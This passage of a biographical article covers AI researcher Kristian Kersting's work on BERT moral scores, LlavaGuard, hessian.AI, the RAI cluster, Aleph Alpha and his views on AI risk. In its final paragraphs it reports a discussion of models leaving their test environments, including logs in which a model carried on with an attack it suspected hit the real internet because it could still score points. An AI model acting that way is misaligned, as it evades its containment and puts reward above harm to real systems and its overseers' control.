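| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Killing people and killing time get different scores, so the score depends on more than the verb. In another test, the method correctly picked the more acceptable of two similar sentences, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, for 84% of 966 pairs. But BERT gave eating meat the same score as stealing. The students and the online group both clearly rejected stealing, but the students were about evenly split on eating meat and most of the online group approved of it.

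A model that matches human ratings does not necessarily understand morality. People write about murder and compliments very differently, and a model can rank the two correctly just by learning those patterns. One also cannot tell from the score how a system would act. Schramowski and colleagues say they do not claim that BERT understands morality, and they warn against using the scores as advice. BERT learned mainly from English-language books and Wikipedia, so its scores reflect the norms of the people who wrote those texts.

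The team still put the scores to practical use by filtering the output of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that writes text one word at a time. Before GPT-2 added each word, the filter scored the text with each likely next word and removed the words that scored too low. When a prompt was already toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 71% of cases without the filter and in 31% with it. An automated tool judged the toxicity, so these figures include its errors.

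Hämmerl and colleagues (2023), including Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting, later applied the method to multilingual models in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. The scores differed between languages, but these differences did not reliably match differences in opinion between countries. BERT and GPT-2 are now long out of date, and developers train current chat models directly on how they should behave.

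The lab's later safety research also uses explicit rules. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained models to check images against a written policy with nine categories, such as violence and self-harm. Each model rates an image as safe or unsafe, names the category and gives a reason. Users can change the policy, for example to allow pictures of cannabis in countries where it is legal.

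On the team's own test set, the larger LlavaGuard model reached about 91% balanced accuracy, against 73% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The test favoured LlavaGuard because the same team had labelled its training images under the same policy. The team also ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million images for training image classifiers, and it rated about 20,000 of them unsafe. People who checked a sample of its ratings on several collections agreed with 88% of them.

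### Prizes and fellowships

The business magazine BILANZ set up the German AI Prize, worth 100,000 euros, mainly to help AI knowledge reach industry, according to BrainLinks-BrainTools' *Cluster Speaker Wolfram Burgard on the jury for the "German AI Prize"*. The first ceremony took place on 26 September 2019. According to Kersting's page, he received his award for "key contributions to the advancement of Artificial Intelligence".

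Accounts differ on who won the prize. Kersting lists it among his own awards. The University of Lübeck's *Prof. Dr. Rueckert Elmar won the 'German AI-Young Researcher Price 2019'*, about another winner at the same ceremony, also names Kersting as the recipient of the main prize. But Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, announced that his Machine Learning Lab had won, and AI•DA credited itself. AI•DA's announcement is weak evidence for a group award, because the same news page regularly attributes individual members' talks and interviews to AI•DA. Kersting most probably received the prize as head of the lab, for the research done there.

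Kersting had some connection to the jury. Burgard, one of its 14 members, had been the second reader of his diploma thesis and had published with him. AI•DA reported in May 2019 that it was also on the jury, but did not name a person. It is not clear whether either connection influenced the decision.

Kersting received two European fellowships in 2019. The European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), which had given him its dissertation award before it changed its name, elected him a fellow in June for "exceptional contributions" to the field. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network that chooses fellows for the quality of their research, also made him a fellow. AI•DA had become a founding member of ELLIS in 2018.

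In 2024 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made Kersting a fellow. Earlier fellows include the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. According to both DFKI's *Kristian Kersting appointed AAAI Fellow* and ProLOEWE's *Honoured*, the fellowship recognised his contributions to statistical relational AI, the field of his Freiburg thesis, and to neuro-symbolic learning, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logical reasoning.

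## hessian.AI, DFKI and a public role

Besides his lab, Kersting helps run a DFKI department, a national research cluster and hessian.AI. He also has a stake in an AI company and often comments in the media on AI.

### A centre shared by 13 universities

Hesse presented hessian.AI on 31 August 2020. According to TU Darmstadt's *Founding of the Hesse Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), 13 universities founded it as a joint institution, with its main site in Darmstadt and a second one in Frankfurt:

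- universities: TU Darmstadt, Frankfurt, Giessen, Marburg and Kassel
- universities of applied sciences: RheinMain, Mittelhessen, Fulda, Darmstadt and Frankfurt
- others: Geisenheim, the University of Art and Design Offenbach and the private Frankfurt School of Finance & Management

The centre does basic research, helps companies use the results and offers AI courses to students of other subjects. It started with 22 scientists and has grown to more than 60 academic members. Five outside reviewers assessed the plan. Bernhard Nebel, whose course in Freiburg had introduced Kersting to AI, was the only one from a computer science department.

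Hesse provided 38 million euros for 2020 to 2024 and spread 20 new professorships across the universities. Marburg received three of them and, idw reported, has filled them all. According to *12 Million Euros for AI Center hessian.AI*, state ministers later handed the centre a grant notice for 12 million euros. The federal research ministry contributed about 19 million euros for one of four national AI service centres, and the federal economics ministry about 5.2 million for a start-up programme.

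The service centre gives researchers access to powerful computers and help using them. An innovation lab at hessian.AI also gives companies access to such computers. hessian.AI has helped develop and train Occiglot, a family of language models.

The state cites the grants that members have won as proof of the centre's success. Some, such as four "LOEWE top professorships", come from Hesse's own research programme. The ten European Research Council grants are better evidence, because Hesse does not decide who gets them.

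Kersting has directed hessian.AI since its founding with Mira Mezini, a professor of computer science at TU Darmstadt. The founding announcement calls them the centre's spokespeople but does not list the decisions they can make. They probably have limited power over staff, since the professors belong to 13 universities. Much of their visible work is representing the centre to ministers, companies and the press.

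### Systems AI and the road to a national cluster

DFKI opened a laboratory at TU Darmstadt in June 2022, and Kersting heads its Foundations of Systems AI department. DFKI's *Strengthening basic AI research* (2022) describes the laboratory's subject, systemic AI, as combining different AI building blocks into larger systems.

Road signs provide an example, which hessian.AI uses in *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence*. A neural network can read the number on a sign, but it takes another kind of knowledge to conclude that a limit of 120 km/h makes no sense in a village. Suppose that a sign is dirty, and that the camera image is four times as likely if the sign reads 120 as it is if the sign reads 20. Suppose also that signs for 20 are a thousand times as common in villages as signs for 120. Multiplying the two ratios gives:

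120 : 20 = (4 × 1) : (1 × 1,000) = 4 : 1,000

The probability that the sign reads 120 is therefore only about 0.4%, although the image alone pointed to 120. With two separate parts, an engineer can correct the knowledge about villages without retraining the network, and can find which part caused a mistake. But somebody has to supply that knowledge and connect it to the network. A large network might also learn the same regularity by itself from enough pictures of villages.

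From 2021 to 2025 the Hessian science ministry funded a project on systems AI called "The Third Wave of AI", with Kersting as a co-spokesperson. It laid the foundations for Reasonable AI (RAI), which applied to become a Cluster of Excellence. These clusters are large research programmes that Germany's federal and state governments fund after a national competition. TU Darmstadt announced on 22 May 2025 that RAI was one of 70 winners from 98 proposals. Its funding began on 1 January 2026.

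Kersting, Mezini and Marcus Rohrbach, another Darmstadt computer scientist, are the spokespersons. DFG's *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence* lists researchers from Darmstadt, Frankfurt, Würzburg, Tübingen, Bremen and Saarland University. According to idw, the 70 clusters receive a total of 539 million euros a year for seven years. That averages 7.7 million a year per cluster, or about 54 million over the seven years, though RAI's share may be higher or lower.

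The cluster's founders have three complaints about current deep learning. It needs so much data and computing power that only a few big companies can afford it. It has trouble with reasoning, common sense and unfamiliar situations. And a trained model does not keep learning from what it encounters, so its developers have to retrain it at great expense. RAI has four labs to work on these problems:

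| Lab | Work |
|---|---|
| Systemic AI | Programming methods for building AI from interchangeable parts and changing it after release |
| Observational AI | Joining perception to reasoning and common-sense knowledge, as in the road sign example |
| Active AI | Agents that explore simulated worlds, set their own learning goals and keep adapting |
| Challenging AI | Tests, some of them based on cognitive science, that reveal what AI systems still get wrong |

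The cluster gave an early demonstration two weeks after it started, when the mayor of Hamburg visited. Schäfer (2026), in *Hamburg's First Mayor Peter Tschentscher Visits the Cluster of Excellence RAI*, describes a vision system that detected movements in real time and showed their direction and speed. Most of the work behind it must have been done before the cluster started.

In July 2026, two papers partly funded by RAI won awards at leading conferences. One introduced VeriTaS, a collection of 25,000 real claims in 54 languages for testing automatic fact-checkers. Its developers add new claims every quarter because the answers to older tests may already be in a model's training data. The other presented FlashSAC, a method for training robots in simulation that cut the training time for a walking humanoid from hours to minutes. Kersting is not an author of either paper. Both results fit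 the cluster's aims of better tests and more efficient learning, but neither shows that a system with a separate reasoning part does better than a general-purpose network.

### Does AI need a new design?

General-purpose neural models have improved very quickly without the designs that RAI favours. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety and efficiency in Tübingen, gave one reason at a press briefing with Kersting in August 2026. He said that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, according to Science Media Center Germany's machine-made transcript, *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). In this training, a model works through many test tasks and receives a reward for solving them. Many researchers think this has made the models very good at solving problems.

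This progress weakens part of the case for the cluster. hessian.AI says in its description that current systems "cannot reason", which is no longer true. The DFG's version, that they "struggle with reasoning", is easier to defend, but it leaves open the possibility that more training will solve the problem.

In February 2025, Kersting and three DFKI colleagues, Antonio Krüger, Andreas Dengel and Philipp Slusallek, responded to the case for scaling in DFKI's *AI Action Summit*. They argue that generative models remain probabilistic systems and do not master "deep symbolic generalisation", roughly the ability to apply an abstract rule correctly to any new case. They also consider such models weak in security, and in transparency and explainability, which they note the EU's AI Act requires. Their alternative is "neuro-explicit" AI, which adds explicit knowledge and formal logic to a neural network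 so that people can check how the system reached a decision.

The four credit "European research" with showing the limits of scaling but do not cite a study. Their point about ability is also weaker now that the models have improved. Their point about checking is stronger, because even a capable system can be right for the wrong reason. Kersting's lab had found this in the plant classifier that relied on the agar instead of the leaf.

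Even so, models don't need a new design for their work to be checked. A general-purpose model can write a program and run it, or write a proof and pass it to a proof checker. Combining learning and logic is useful here, as Kersting has long argued, but the logic is in an outside tool. RAI would have to show that building learning and logic together gives better or cheaper results.

The argument is also about cost. When RAI won its funding, Rohrbach said in *Reasonable and safe* that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how efficiently developers could make progress. But DeepSeek's language models are general-purpose neural networks too, so they are evidence for cheaper training but not for RAI's designs.

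Kersting was more cautious about DeepSeek in an interview with Klaus Lüber, *We are at the very forefront of research* (2025). He said that a hedge fund finances the company, that small models need training too, and that Europe still lacks efficient infrastructure for it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had announced a plan to simulate a human cell, and Kersting said it would be "ridiculous" if he could not use a large model for that. But Kersting questioned whether building ever bigger models is the best approach, and said researchers still know too little about which size suits which problem.

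### Aleph Alpha

Kersting was an early investor in Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg start-up that set out to build large language models in Europe. He also runs Lab1141 at TU Darmstadt with the company's research arm. The lab studies safe and transparent generative AI, according to PyCon DE's *Kristian Kersting*. Aleph Alpha pays for the lab, so a company in which he has a financial interest funds some of his research.

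In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced it had raised more than 500 million dollars from investors including the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had only about 60 employees around that time. Germany's economy minister appeared beside the founder, Jonas Andrulis, for the announcement. The business newspaper Handelsblatt put Andrulis on its cover, which the company's first investor thought might be a joke.

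Aleph Alpha has since moved away from competing with the American developers. Romano Roth, whom the Swiss newspaper NZZ quoted on the change, writes that the company is turning from its own large language model to services for the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The group also runs a cloud business, Stackit, for European customers who distrust American providers. Some observers see the change as a setback, but Roth writes that experts see more potential in a European cloud than in competing with American and Chinese models.

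Kersting discloses his investment in Aleph Alpha on his own page. The biography at the end of the interview with Lüber mentions both the investment and the lab, but the interview itself doesn't. In it, Kersting named Aleph Alpha as one of four examples of German success, alongside Celonis, Black Forest Labs and Helsing. When Lüber objected that Aleph Alpha had not produced a model to rival those of OpenAI or Google, Kersting replied that American companies could draw on far more money, and defended the strategy of smaller, specialised models.

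At the briefing in August 2026, Kersting advised journalists to keep in mind that AI companies preparing to go public want to make money. The moderator had introduced him by his posts at TU Darmstadt and hessian.AI, without mentioning Aleph Alpha. The same advice applies to his own views on the European AI market, but less to his views on combining logic and learning, which he had been working on for almost two decades when Aleph Alpha was founded.

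### Explaining AI and advising on research

Kersting edited *Wie Maschinen lernen* ("How machines learn", 2019) with Christoph Lampert and Constantin Rothkopf. It explains machine learning through the everyday life of a character called Lisa, without complicated formulas. He also co-founded the KI-Klub, which brings AI experts together with politicians, journalists and the public, and wrote a regular column for the newspaper Welt.

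In *To the moon and back again*, one of these columns, Kersting (2021) called for a European AI research organisation modelled on CERN, the physics centre in Geneva. Its main task would be to combine deep learning with reasoning and make AI more energy-efficient. He cited an estimate that training GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, took 190,000 kilowatt-hours. That would power a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, for more than 1,000 years. The comparison makes GPT-3 look less efficient than it was, since many people can use a model once it has been trained, as he acknowledged. In February 2025 he repeated the call for a "CERN for AI" in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, together with Holger Hoos, a professor of AI at RWTH Aachen.

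Since 2021, he has also helped select the winners of the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship, a German award for bringing in leading researchers from abroad. He joined an academic advisory council for the state of Lower Saxony in 2023, and in 2024 he joined a strategy committee of the Leibniz Association, a group of research institutes. He was a councillor of the AAAI from 2022 to 2025 and secretary-treasurer of IJCAI, which organises a major AI conference, from 2021 to 2026.

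### Statements on risk and regulation

In 2018 Kersting told AI Matters that AI was harder than many people thought. He said this when he named *Ex Machina* as his favourite AI film because the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person, shapes its plot.

Asked for his worst AI nightmare in Goethe-Institut's *Kristian Kersting*, he said it was people not wanting to see "the great chances that AI systems provide". In Goethe-Institut's *I don't see why machines can't be creative*, a longer conversation from the early days of hessian.AI, he did not consider every use of AI good. He said he did not want an atomic bomb, let alone one controlled by an autonomous AI system. But he thought Germans tended to discuss everything before they started, and he wanted them to be more willing to try things out.

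Many researchers were more worried. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

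At a press briefing that December, Science Media Center Germany's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the moderator mentioned the open letters and asked Kersting how close researchers were to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human abilities. Kersting did not comment on the letters. He said he did not expect AGI in the foreseeable future because the tasks were far too difficult, but that it was sensible to discuss regulation now and put it into practice.

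He thought that more was missing than researchers already had. For example, a single system would need to grasp objects as skilfully as people do and be able to learn the cello as well as the violin. He did not regard mathematics as essential and found social norms much more interesting. Language models have since become very good at mathematics, but this does not refute him, because he had already said it would not be decisive. However, he had also noted that people treated chess as the great test of machine intelligence until machines mastered it, and a sceptic who drops each test once a machine passes it can never be proved wrong.

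Kersting also argued that researchers in Germany may not be allowed to achieve AGI. Cloning is illegal there, and he saw no difference between cloning in biology and in silicon, though he wanted to hear what lawyers thought. The comparison is weak because a system could have all human abilities without being a copy of any person. He had made a similar point to the Goethe-Institut, saying that AI is not always about imitating humans.

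Hoos, his later co-author on the CERN article, went much further at the same briefing, saying that research aimed at creating AGI should be banned. He agreed with Kersting that AGI was still a long way off, but argued that society was not remotely ready to handle it responsibly. He added that after the surprise of ChatGPT, hardly anyone wanted to rule out another sudden leap. This seriously challenges Kersting's approach, because a forecast that AGI is far away offers little protection if it may be wrong and preparation takes years.

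By March 2025 Kersting was defending the EU's AI Act. He told Lüber it would be "negligent" not to regulate AI sensibly, though he warned against overregulation. He expected demand for well-regulated and therefore reliable systems to grow. "We don't need an AI religion, we need AI enlightenment," he said, meaning that a few people should not decide what everyone else believes about AI.

In his opening answer in August 2026, he gave more weight to the dangers than he had in his Goethe-Institut reply. He said language models could cause considerable harm as well as bring great benefits, often through the same ability. A model that helps a beginner to program can also help someone write malicious software. He called for neither euphoria nor alarmism. When Anne Lauscher, a professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, said that giving capable models internet access and thousands of tools increased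 the risk, he asked whether anyone had measured that increase.

Kersting also objected to the word "breakout" being used when AI systems left their test environments. He said the word made the systems sound human, as if they were aware of being locked in, and that in many of these cases the developers had greatly reduced the safety measures.

Geiping described logs from a British government test in which a model, in its written reasoning, first treated its attack as part of a simulation, then wrote that the target looked like the real internet, and continued because it could still score points. The logs point to a further problem, because weak safety measures can explain why such an attack succeeds but not why the model attempts it.
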